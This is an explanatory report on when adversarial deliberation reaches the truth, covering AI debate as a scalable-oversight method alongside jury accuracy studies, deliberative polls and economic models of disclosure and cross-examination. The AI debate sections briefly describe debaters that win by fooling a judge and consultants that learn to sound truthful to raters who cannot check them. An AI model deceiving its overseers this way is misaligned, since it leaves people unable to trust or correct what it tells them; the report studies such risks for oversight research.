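# When structured adversarial deliberation finds the truth, and what this means for human oversight of AI

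## What is structured adversarial deliberation, and how is its accuracy measured?

Structured adversarial deliberation is a family of procedures in which advocates for opposing answers argue their case to other people, who then decide between the answers, usually after discussing them. The jury trial is the best-known example. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, which bring randomly chosen members of the public together to consider a policy question, work similarly. Since 2018, AI researchers have also studied debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise machines that know more than they do. Supporters hope that hearing both sides will make people right more often. The worry is that people will side with whoever argues better.

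### The three parts

In adversarial presentation, advocates with opposed goals each argue one side, and someone else then decides. Deliberation, in the narrow sense, is discussion among the people who must decide, before they do so. A decision rule, such as majority vote, then turns their individual views into a result. In this report, a "judge" is anyone who decides between the arguments, including jurors, panel members, paid participants in experiments and AI models. A "trial judge" is the official who presides over a court.

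| Procedure | Do advocates present? | Do judges discuss? | What produces the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury trial | Yes: two opposed parties, each trying to win | Yes, in private | Unanimity or a large majority, depending on the court |
| Deliberative poll | Partly: competing experts and politicians answer participants' questions | Yes, in small groups with trained moderators | Nothing: organisers compare individual answers from before and after |
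| Citizens' assembly | Partly: experts and interest groups give evidence, not always on opposed sides | Yes, in small groups with facilitators | Usually a vote on recommendations |
| AI debate | Yes: two AI systems | No, in the original proposal, which has a single judge | The judge picks a winner |

A deliberative poll is unusual in that it ends with a second poll instead of a verdict. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random, representative sample and then invite its members to spend a weekend on the issue, with balanced briefing materials and a chance to question experts who disagree.

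Each part of a deliberation can raise or lower accuracy on its own, so a good experiment measures the parts separately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked groups of human judges for an answer before they read an AI debate, after they read it, and after they discussed it. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, though the rise was not statistically significant, and was 62% after the discussion. If they had asked only at the beginning and the end, they might have credited the discussion with a gain that came before it.

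### AI debate and consultancy

AI developers train their models partly by having people score or compare a model's outputs, then pushing the model towards whatever scored well. This stops working when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided.

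*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes one such method, AI debate, as a game. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the systems for winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport problem or its solution, but can follow both. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a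 single game of Go between strong players. The best opening move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but the one game is evidence about the rest, because either player would have taken a better line if they had seen one.

A mathematical example shows how debate can help a weak judge check a claim. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is more than the judge can count. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way, and so on. After about 30 halvings, the two are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time can handle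 problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution, and problems in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains NP and is generally thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real systems do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Arithmetic guarantees this in the prime-counting game, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and a capable opponent can find it. Arguments about medicine or economic policy have no such guarantee, and Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead both systems towards it, but otherwise the same training rewards whichever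 system is better at fooling the judge.

They also saw the courts as a useful analogy, since lawyers and expert witnesses regularly explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They thought that understanding better when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing AI debate. The original game differs from a trial in that both systems may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie, whereas a defence lawyer cannot switch sides. A debater can also win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest. However, experiments usually assign one debater the wrong answer, which makes them more like a trial.

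How well debate works depends heavily on the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested that debate acts as an amplifier, improving the answers of a judge who is biased but willing to be corrected and worsening those of a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice. They describe this picture as intuition, and it implies that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it. They proposed testing it with experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge.

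To learn whether the second debater adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it before choosing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established consultancy as a baseline, at first with people as well as AI systems as consultants. The consultants argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right 50% of the time. They had twice as much space as a debater, so that judges could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

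Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful to people who cannot check its claims. The consultant is as likely to be wrong as right, while an AI assistant in ordinary use may well be right more than half the time, as they point out. If a procedure beats consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps against an adviser this unreliable. A separate comparison is needed to tell whether the procedure also beats leaving the judge to answer alone.

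### Four measures of accuracy

Showing that a procedure makes people more accurate requires a ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of what the judge decides. The most direct approach is to use tasks with known answers. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. This information asymmetry lets researchers imitate an expert who knows more than the judge while keeping an answer key. The weakness of this approach is that questions with an answer key differ from the questions people would want to debate. The story questions came from a set that included a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly, which excluded anything careful readers disagreed on. An AI system that reasons better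 than its judge may also pose a different problem from one that has only read a text the judge has not.

Real trials have no answer key, so researchers compare the jury's verdict with a second opinion on the same case, typically by asking the trial judge what verdict they would have given. Much of what is known about how often juries err starts from these comparisons. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the jury and the judge agree in 80 cases out of 100. In each of the other 20, one of them must be wrong, so they made at least 20 mistakes between them. They could also both be wrong in any number of the 80 cases where they agreed, since they heard the same witnesses and could have been misled in the same way.

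Studies of deliberative polls can test participants' knowledge by asking them the same factual questions before and after. The political scientists Fishkin and Luskin describe a design with three questionnaires, including one at the initial interview and another on arrival at the event, which can help separate what people learn at home from what they learn at the event. These tests measure accuracy only on the questions the organisers included, and people may do better the second time partly because they remember the questions. Knowing more facts about pensions also does not guarantee a sounder choice between pension schemes.

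Where specialists largely agree, researchers can compare the judges' conclusion with expert consensus. This method comes closest to testing the questions that matter in public life, such as whether a medicine is safe. But experts can make the same mistake, particularly if they trained in the same way and rely on the same studies. The method also can't be used where experts are divided, and it is little help with the choices between competing values that many citizens' assemblies face.

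Organisers most often report a change of opinion, which is not in itself a gain in accuracy on any of these measures. Involve's *deliberative polling*, a guide to the method, explains that people take the shift in answers to represent what the public would conclude if it were better informed. This may be true, but the shift alone cannot establish it. If 60 out of 100 people have the right answer before a debate, and 15 then switch from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, 30 people have changed their minds but accuracy is still 60%. Carro and colleagues therefore recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, and counted reversals in both directions. The starting point matters just as much. Their single judges were only 57.6% correct after an AI debate, but this was a gain of 16.3 percentage points from the 41.3% at which they began.

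A group's opinion can even move in the wrong direction without anyone lying or reasoning badly. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) gives an example in which three people each hold three pieces of evidence, with five of the nine pieces favoring the better option and four the worse. Two of the people have two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the better option leads by two votes to one. The dissenter, hoping to correct what looks like a mistake, reveals their two pieces for the worse option. Each of the others now has three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, and changes sides. The group now unanimously favors the worse option, and because nobody disagrees, nobody has a reason to reveal the remaining evidence.

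### Majorities and shared errors

The classic argument for having several judges is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of judges, n, vote between two answers, one of them correct, and that each judge is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with n and approaches 1.

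If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For larger groups, one adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the judges are right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a large group is almost sure to be wrong.

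| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with shared evidence that sometimes misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 75.0% |

The last column drops the assumption of independence. Suppose that in three cases out of four the evidence points the right way and each judge is right 70% of the time, while in the fourth it misleads and each is right only 30% of the time. A single judge is still right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of 101 judges is nearly always right in the first kind of case and nearly always wrong in the second, so its accuracy is about 75%, and adding more judges will not raise it. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give the example of an innocent defendant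 who looks exactly like the murderer on the CCTV recording. A larger jury would see the same recording and make the same mistake.

Secret ballots do not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Adding more people cannot make a group more accurate than its shared evidence allows.

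Even a weak correlation between judges' errors removes most of the benefit of a large panel. In the example above, the correlation between any two judges' errors is only 0.125. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of AI models as judges, implies that K judges whose errors have correlation ρ average out chance error about as well as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.125, 101 judges are therefore worth between seven and eight independent ones. The errors of copies of one AI model are far more strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated answers from models of the Qwen3 family on one test, which makes five judges worth barely more than one.

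Deliberation gives judges more evidence in common. Their votes become more alike, so counting them adds less, but each judge may also become more likely to be right. In the example, if discussion exposed the misleading evidence in half of the bad cases, so that judges were right 70% of the time in those too, the maximum accuracy of a large majority would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

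## How often do juries reach the right verdict?

The best-known comparison of juries with trial judges dates from the 1950s, when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked 555 trial judges for their own verdicts in 3,576 jury trials. They published the answers in *The American Jury* (1966). Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, made the same comparison for trials in 2000 and 2001. They used questionnaires that the National Center for State Courts, an American research body, had collected for a study of hung juries, which are juries that cannot agree on a verdict. If we leave hung juries out, the two sets of trials look much alike:

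| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | National Center for State Courts, 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquits, trial judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicts, trial judge would acquit | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Total agreement | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62% | 62% |

Agreement of nearly 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because juries and trial judges both convict most defendants. In the later trials, juries convicted about 70% of the time, and the trial judges would have convicted about 82% of the time. If each had reached verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed in 62% of trials, with both convicting in about 57% and both acquitting in between 5% and 6%.

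Agreement also varied widely between courts. It was 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, and 88% in Los Angeles, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington, DC. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that these differences may partly reflect which cases reach trial in each place, since lawyers consider the local juries when deciding whether to bargain or go to trial.

### From agreement to accuracy

The statistician Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out how to get from agreement to accuracy without treating either verdict as the truth. Suppose the jury and the trial judge are each right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate r is therefore:

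r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = ½ × (1 + √(2r − 1))

With r at 0.77, the square root is about 0.735 and p is about 0.87. Kalven and Zeisel's 80% gives 0.89. By these estimates, juries get roughly one verdict in eight or nine wrong. The equation has a second solution, 0.13 for the later trials, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree most of the time. Spencer uses the higher solution, so any error from that choice overstates the jury's accuracy.

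Assuming that judge and jury make mistakes independently probably also makes the jury look more accurate than it is, since a case that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. If 5 of the 77 points of agreement exist only because the two tend to be right or wrong on the same cases, 72 points are left to use in the equation, and p falls to about 0.83. The agreement figures don't show how large this correction should be. Spencer subtracts 11.5 points and gets 78%.

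Trial judges may also be more accurate than juries. If they are right 10 percentage points more often, the jury's accuracy is 82%, even if judges and juries make mistakes independently. Spencer therefore treats 87% as a ceiling. But the ceiling applies to whichever of the two is less accurate, and Spencer argues only that this is plausibly the jury, because trial judges know more law and sometimes see evidence that jurors do not. However, the judges were answering a questionnaire that had no effect on the case, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about a real verdict. If juries are the more accurate of the two, their accuracy could be above 87%.

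### False convictions and false acquittals

An overall error rate combines two very different mistakes, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. To separate them, Spencer used a latent-class model, which treats the true verdict as an unseen variable and estimates it from patterns in the observed data. For 271 of the later trials, these data were the judge's and jury's verdicts and their ratings of the strength of the evidence. The table gives the estimates from Spencer's preferred version of the model, with standard errors (a measure of how far chance might have moved each figure) in brackets.

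| | Jury | Trial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of not-guilty defendants convicted | 25% (7) | 37% (9) |
| Share of guilty defendants acquitted | 14% (3) | 2% (2) |
| Share of convicted defendants who were not guilty | 10% (3) | 13% (5) |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 17% (3) | 12% (4) |

By the model's estimate, 28% of defendants were not guilty. Out of 1,000 such defendants, juries would convict 70 of the 280 who were not guilty and acquit about 100 of the 720 who were guilty. A companion paper, *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007), compares this balance of errors with the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The juries made about 1.4 false acquittals for each false conviction. The trial judges would have made about 0.13, so nearly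 all their mistakes were false convictions. The judges were 5 percentage points more accurate overall than the juries, but the standard error was also 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

These estimates are imprecise and depend on the choice of model. Two standard errors either side of the 25% figure give a range from 11% to 39%. A simpler model, which Spencer rejected because it fitted the trials less well, gives 6% for the same rate. Both models assume that the jury and the trial judge err independently, given the true verdict and the two ratings of the evidence. This assumption fails if a convincing witness misleads both.

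The trials also aren't a representative sample. The National Center for State Courts chose Los Angeles and Washington because of concerns about hung juries, Maricopa County because of an unusual procedure for deadlocked juries, and the Bronx partly because of its volume of cases. The share of trials it covered also varied from place to place. Spencer warns against applying the results to any other trials and calls them "no basis for action other than future studies."

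A verdict can be correct about whether the defendant committed the crime or about whether the evidence met the legal standard of proof. Spencer wanted to measure the first, but the model may class a guilty defendant as not guilty if the evidence was thin and both the jury and the trial judge favored acquittal. Some disagreements between juries and trial judges may be about the standard itself, and need not mean that either misread the facts. In trials where the judge rated the evidence as middling, Eisenberg and colleagues counted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, and 10 whom the jury convicted and the judge would have acquitted. They conclude that juries require stronger evidence than judges do before they convict.

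### What exonerations measure

Exonerations offer a more direct check. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that the National Registry of Exonerations lists 3,797 American cases since 1989 in which a court, prosecutor or governor cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerged. Dividing this number by all convictions would give a tiny but meaningless error rate, because nobody ever looks for new evidence in most cases. About 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, and few of those convictions receive any later review.

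Death sentences are the exception, because lawyers and courts review them repeatedly. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) covers the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. This figure understates the share who were wrongly convicted, for two reasons. Many had been sentenced only recently, and exonerations took about ten years on average. More than a third had also had their sentences reduced to prison terms, after which lawyers and courts largely stop looking for errors. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still under threat.

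Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial before it ends. Exoneration takes the place of death, and removal from death row takes the place of leaving the trial. They estimated that if everyone sentenced to death had stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years, 4.1% would have been exonerated (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They consider this conservative, because some innocent prisoners are never identified and because courts seem more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt. A few of the exonerated may have been guilty. If one in ten were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

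This 4.1% is best compared with Spencer's figure of 10% for convicted defendants who were not guilty, rather than the 17%, because Gross and colleagues estimate how many people sentenced to death were innocent. The two figures still cover different crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary, which would raise the error rate. Jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment, which lowers the rate among those sentenced to death. Gross and colleagues say that their result cannot be extended to other crimes.

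Exonerations also leave out false acquittals, which make up more than half of the jury errors in Spencer's model. But a court exonerates a particular person on particular evidence, whereas Spencer's model cannot identify which of the 271 verdicts were wrong. The death-row figure therefore seems more trustworthy than Spencer's, though it covers a much smaller part of what juries do.

### What deliberation adds

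To measure how much jurors gain from talking to each other, researchers need to know what the jurors thought beforehand, which comparing the jury's verdict with the trial judge's cannot show. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first ballot, and found that the side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and reached about the same figure.

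If the majority on the first ballot wins nine times out of ten, discussion after that ballot can raise or lower accuracy by at most about ten percentage points compared with just counting the ballot. Unless we know the correct verdicts, we can't tell whether the reversals were mostly corrections or mostly mistakes.

The reversals do have a direction, at least in the laboratory. In a 1988 meta-analysis of 12 studies, the psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that when two thirds of jurors began in favour of acquittal, the jury acquitted 94% of the time. When two thirds began in favour of conviction, it convicted only 67% of the time. Devine and colleagues later pooled more studies. Their results for six-person juries, nearly all of them mock juries, are as follows:

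| Jurors for conviction and acquittal at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

An evenly split jury was more than three times as likely to acquit as to convict, probably because of the standard of proof. A juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while one arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt. This pull towards acquittal would help explain why juries are more lenient than trial judges, although jurors may also start out with a higher threshold for conviction than judges do.

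It is less clear that real juries behave this way. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5 of 10 evenly split juries convicted, and in a later study 71% of 24 such juries did. Both results come from small samples and rely on jurors' memories of the first vote, but they suggest that the pull towards acquittal is not strong. Devine and colleagues conclude that it may be weaker or less reliable in actual trials.

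First majorities may succeed because a larger faction usually has more arguments to offer, rather than because jurors conform. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which some members of the majority argued for the opposite verdict. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each side rather than the number of supporters.

The first ballot is also a flawed starting point for measuring the effect of deliberation. The psychologists Jessica Salerno and Shari Diamond argue in *The Promise of a Cognitive Perspective on Jury Deliberation* (2010) that many jurors are undecided when deliberation begins. A researcher who makes them choose between guilty and not guilty may record a preference they don't have. If they make up their minds while listening to the others, deliberation has influenced them more than the count of reversals suggests.

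The timing of the first ballot matters for the same reason. *Inside the Jury* (Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 1983) distinguished verdict-driven juries, which vote at once and then argue about the verdict, from evidence-driven juries, which go through the evidence and vote later. In its mock trials, 28% of juries were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven and the rest were mixed. An evidence-driven jury has already had a long discussion by its first ballot, so even when the majority on that ballot goes on to win, discussion may still have affected the verdict.

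In *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, Ellsworth (1989) recorded the first hour of deliberation in 18 mock juries that had watched a shortened version of the same videotaped murder trial. Half began with a vote and half with the evidence. Those that postponed voting talked more, brought out more facts and spent more time on the important issues. Hastie and colleagues' explanation is that people who have voted in public feel committed to their position and start defending it. However, the juries chose how to begin, so the more careful ones may have been less inclined to vote early. None was expected to reach a verdict within the hour, so the experiment can't show which approach leads to better verdicts.

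Ellsworth's recordings show that discussion can correct jurors' factual mistakes. The defendant claimed that the victim had attacked him with a razor, but the coroner had found the razor folded in the victim's back pocket. Jurors suggested that the dying man or a passer-by might have put it there, and most juries eventually rejected these ideas as far-fetched. After an hour, no jury was still mistaken about an important fact. Jurors who had deliberated also did better on a factual test than people who had only watched the trial.

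The jurors did no better on the law, averaging 11.7 correct answers on 18 true-or-false questions about the trial judge's instructions, which Ellsworth says was not significantly different from guessing. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it went from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right. The case was also short and simple, and how jurors cope with expert witnesses is a separate question.

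Deliberation may also reduce the effect of fear on verdicts. In *The Effect of Deliberation on Jury Verdicts*, Tait and Goodman-Delahunty staged a mock trial of a man accused of bombing a Sydney train. Deliberation lowered the conviction rate, and the drop was largest among the jurors most afraid of terrorism. This would be an improvement if fear had made them too ready to convict, but because the case was fictional, the study cannot show whether it had.

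### Juries that do not deliberate

In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Hedden proposes that jurors reach a verdict without free discussion. They could vote by secret ballot, or each could state a probability of guilt and the court would average the answers. They could also use the Delphi method, a structured procedure that constrains how group members exchange views.

One of Hedden's arguments comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem does not apply to whether the defendant did it, because jurors share the same evidence, but Hedden replies that jurors should be answering a narrower question, whether the evidence in court proves guilt. Jurors who do not confer can be independent on that question, so the theorem can apply. Hedden concedes that the argument is not conclusive, since deliberation might improve each juror's judgement enough to outweigh the loss of independence.

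Hedden's other arguments are empirical. Deliberation improved mock jurors' memory of a trial only slightly, but made them more confident whether or not they were right. In mock civil trials, it made damage awards less predictable. Hedden also cites a survey of about 3,500 real jurors, in which 38% of juries included at least one person who would privately have given a different verdict. These jurors may have gone along with the others because of social pressure, or because they wanted to go home. But the survey is weak evidence of wrong verdicts, because a single dissenter on a jury of twelve would also have been outvoted in a secret ballot.

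Ellsworth's findings count against the proposal, since a secret ballot would leave jurors' factual mistakes uncorrected. Nobody appears to have tested the two kinds of jury against each other on cases with a known answer. In the pooled mock-jury results, 365 six-person juries began 4–2 for conviction, of which 72 acquitted and 129 hung. Another 344 began 4–2 for acquittal, of which 12 convicted and 59 hung. Counting the first votes by simple majority would have produced 201 more convictions from the first group and 71 more acquittals from the second. A court could offset the extra convictions by requiring more than a simple majority to convict, and Hedden suggests that a larger jury with a demanding threshold, such as 23 votes out of 24, might protect defendants better than unanimity among twelve.

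## Does hearing two opposing advocates bring out the truth?

Jurors can weigh only the evidence the two sides present. Defenders of the adversarial system think this is usually enough, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other wants to hide. Economists have worked out when this argument should hold, and experimenters have tested parts of it on paid participants.

### When each side reveals what helps it

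The basic result comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They consider parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a builder bursts a pipe and floods a shop's stockroom, and the shop owner sues. Three documents bear on the size of the loss:

- Stock records show that goods worth $60,000 were in the room.
- A photograph shows that $20,000 worth of them sat on a high shelf and stayed dry.
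- A bill shows that cleaning the room cost $10,000.

The correct award is $60,000 − $20,000 + $10,000, or $50,000. If the judge hears only the owner, the owner will produce the records and the bill, withhold the photograph and ask for $70,000. If the judge hears only the builder, the builder will produce only the photograph, and a judge who takes the evidence at face value will award nothing. When both sides appear, the owner produces the records and the bill, the builder produces the photograph, and the judge only has to do the sum. If any document were missing, the award would be too high or too low, and the side harmed by the error could correct it by producing the document. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

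A shrewd judge might not need the builder. If the judge knows that a photograph exists and the owner does not produce it, the judge can assume that it shows a lot of dry stock. An owner whose photograph shows only a little dry stock would then do better to produce it. Once those owners have come forward, the judge can assume that the remaining photographs show even more dry stock, and so on until the judge can infer from an owner's silence exactly what the photograph shows. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition between the parties. An unsophisticated judge does need it, and can rely on it only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

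Most people seem closer to the unsophisticated judge. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) asked laboratory participants to interpret what a single informed person chose to disclose. Participants were not suspicious enough when that person disclosed nothing, so the informed person could often benefit from withholding information. Behaviour moved slowly towards full disclosure only when participants learned after each round what the other person had withheld. An opponent is therefore most useful to a judge who would not think to ask about the photograph.

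### What happens when the conditions fail

The flood example assumes that the documents are genuine, that both sides have all of them, that producing them costs nothing, and that the two sides want opposite things. If the photograph also showed that the owner and the builder had both broken fire regulations, both might want to keep it from the judge.

Suppose instead that there are no documents, and each side just states a figure. Economists call this cheap talk, because speakers face no penalty for lying and nobody can check what they say. In the standard model, by Crawford and Sobel (1982), one informed person advises a decision-maker, and the advice gets vaguer as their interests diverge. Beyond a certain point it contains no information. The owner will claim a large loss and the builder a small one whatever happened, so the judge learns nothing from hearing both. In theory, several speakers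 can convey more if the question has more than one dimension and their biases point in different directions. *Communication with Multiple Senders*, by Vespa and Wilson, tested this in a laboratory and found that speakers exaggerated and usually conveyed only part of what they knew.

Expert testimony often falls between documents and cheap talk, since an expert can offer either sound evidence or something that merely looks like it. *Dueling Experts Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification* models this case, with each expert presenting sound evidence if it favours their side and fabricating some if it does not. The experts therefore always contradict each other, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. Competition brings out the truth in this model because one expert always presents whatever sound evidence is available. But the judge sometimes mistakes that evidence for fabrication,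 so whether the decision is right depends on the judge's ability to recognise sound evidence.

#### A fact that only one side can find

If only the owner has the photograph, the builder can't produce it and the award will be $70,000. The common law's main remedy is cross-examination, which the jurist John Henry Wigmore called "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, note that there is little theory or evidence about whether it works, and in their model it can do harm.

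In their model, the plaintiff produces one favourable piece of evidence, and the court does not know whether a second, decisive piece exists. If it exists and favours the defendant, the plaintiff has withheld it. The defendant's lawyer can ask questions that tend to expose a plaintiff who is hiding something, but some honest plaintiffs also fail under the same questions. The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail either way, and so makes the questions as harsh as they can be while the court still counts a failure against the plaintiff. At that point, a plaintiff who fails is just as likely to be in the right as in the wrong. Ruling against these plaintiffs therefore leads to as many mistakes as ruling for them would, and cross-examination has only changed who suffers from the mistakes.

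Cross-examination also makes both sides less willing to look for evidence. In one numerical example, the lawyer's questions trip up 85% of the plaintiffs who hid something and 44% of those who did not. Honest plaintiffs win less often, so they gain less from searching, and the chance that the plaintiff finds the evidence drops from 86% to 79%. The defendant can rely on cross-examination instead of searching, so the defendant's chance of finding it drops from 50% to 31%. The court ends up with less evidence and makes more mistakes than it would without cross-examination.

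Fluet and Lanzi find that re-examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions after cross-examination, undoes much of this damage. For any given evidence, the court then makes fewer mistakes than it would without either kind of questioning. Plaintiffs still search less for evidence than they would if nobody could question them, so the court could make more or fewer mistakes overall. The percentages come from invented inputs and don't measure how often real witnesses fail. But the reasoning suggests that a procedure which lets one side attack the other's honesty should also allow a reply.

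#### Unequal resources

A judge who hears each side's most favorable evidence may reach a fair result because their exaggerations cancel out. This works only if both sides can exaggerate equally. Suppose that estimates of the shop's loss are scattered evenly between $0 and $100,000, with the true loss in the middle. Each side commissions nine estimates and shows the judge only the one that helps it most. On average, the owner's highest will be $90,000 and the builder's lowest will be $10,000, so splitting the difference gives the correct $50,000. If the builder can afford only one estimate, it will be $50,000 on average, and splitting the difference gives $70,000.

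Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that works from each side's most favourable evidence with an investigator who averages a whole sample. Neither is always better, because the investigator is neutral but the parties know more about where to look. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion about criminal trials. In their model, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But what each defendant can spend depends on their wealth, whereas the state controls all the spending under the inquisitorial procedure, in which the court investigates.

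An inequality between advocates can also grow as they respond to it. In *Information gatekeepers*, two adversaries pay to gather evidence that will influence a decision. When evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, that side gathers less and the other gathers more.

Adding a second advocate, even one with equal resources, can leave the judge worse off if disclosure is expensive. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that each advocate may then disclose less because it expects the other's evidence to inform the judge anyway.

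### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

In the cases discussed so far, the parties mostly already had their evidence or looked for it because they wanted to win. A court or government that wants information could instead hire one neutral person to investigate both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this may cost more than hiring two partisans.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. A search for good evidence in favour of raising it succeeds 40% of the time, as does a search for good evidence in favour of lowering it. Each search takes $100 worth of effort. The city changes the limit if it receives evidence on one side only, and otherwise leaves it alone. It cannot observe effort, so it can only pay a bonus that depends on what it decides.

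A lone investigator who earns a bonus whenever the limit changes will collect it 40% of the time after searching on one side. Searching on both sides raises this only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence on one side often cancels evidence on the other. The bonus must be at least $1,250 to make the second search worthwhile for those extra eight percentage points. The city could instead hire two advocates and pay each a bonus if it moves the limit in their direction. If both search, each collects 24% of the time, and an advocate who does not search collects nothing, so a bonus of about $417 is enough to make both search. The city gets the same evidence either way, but pays an average of $600 to the investigator and $200 in total to the two advocates.

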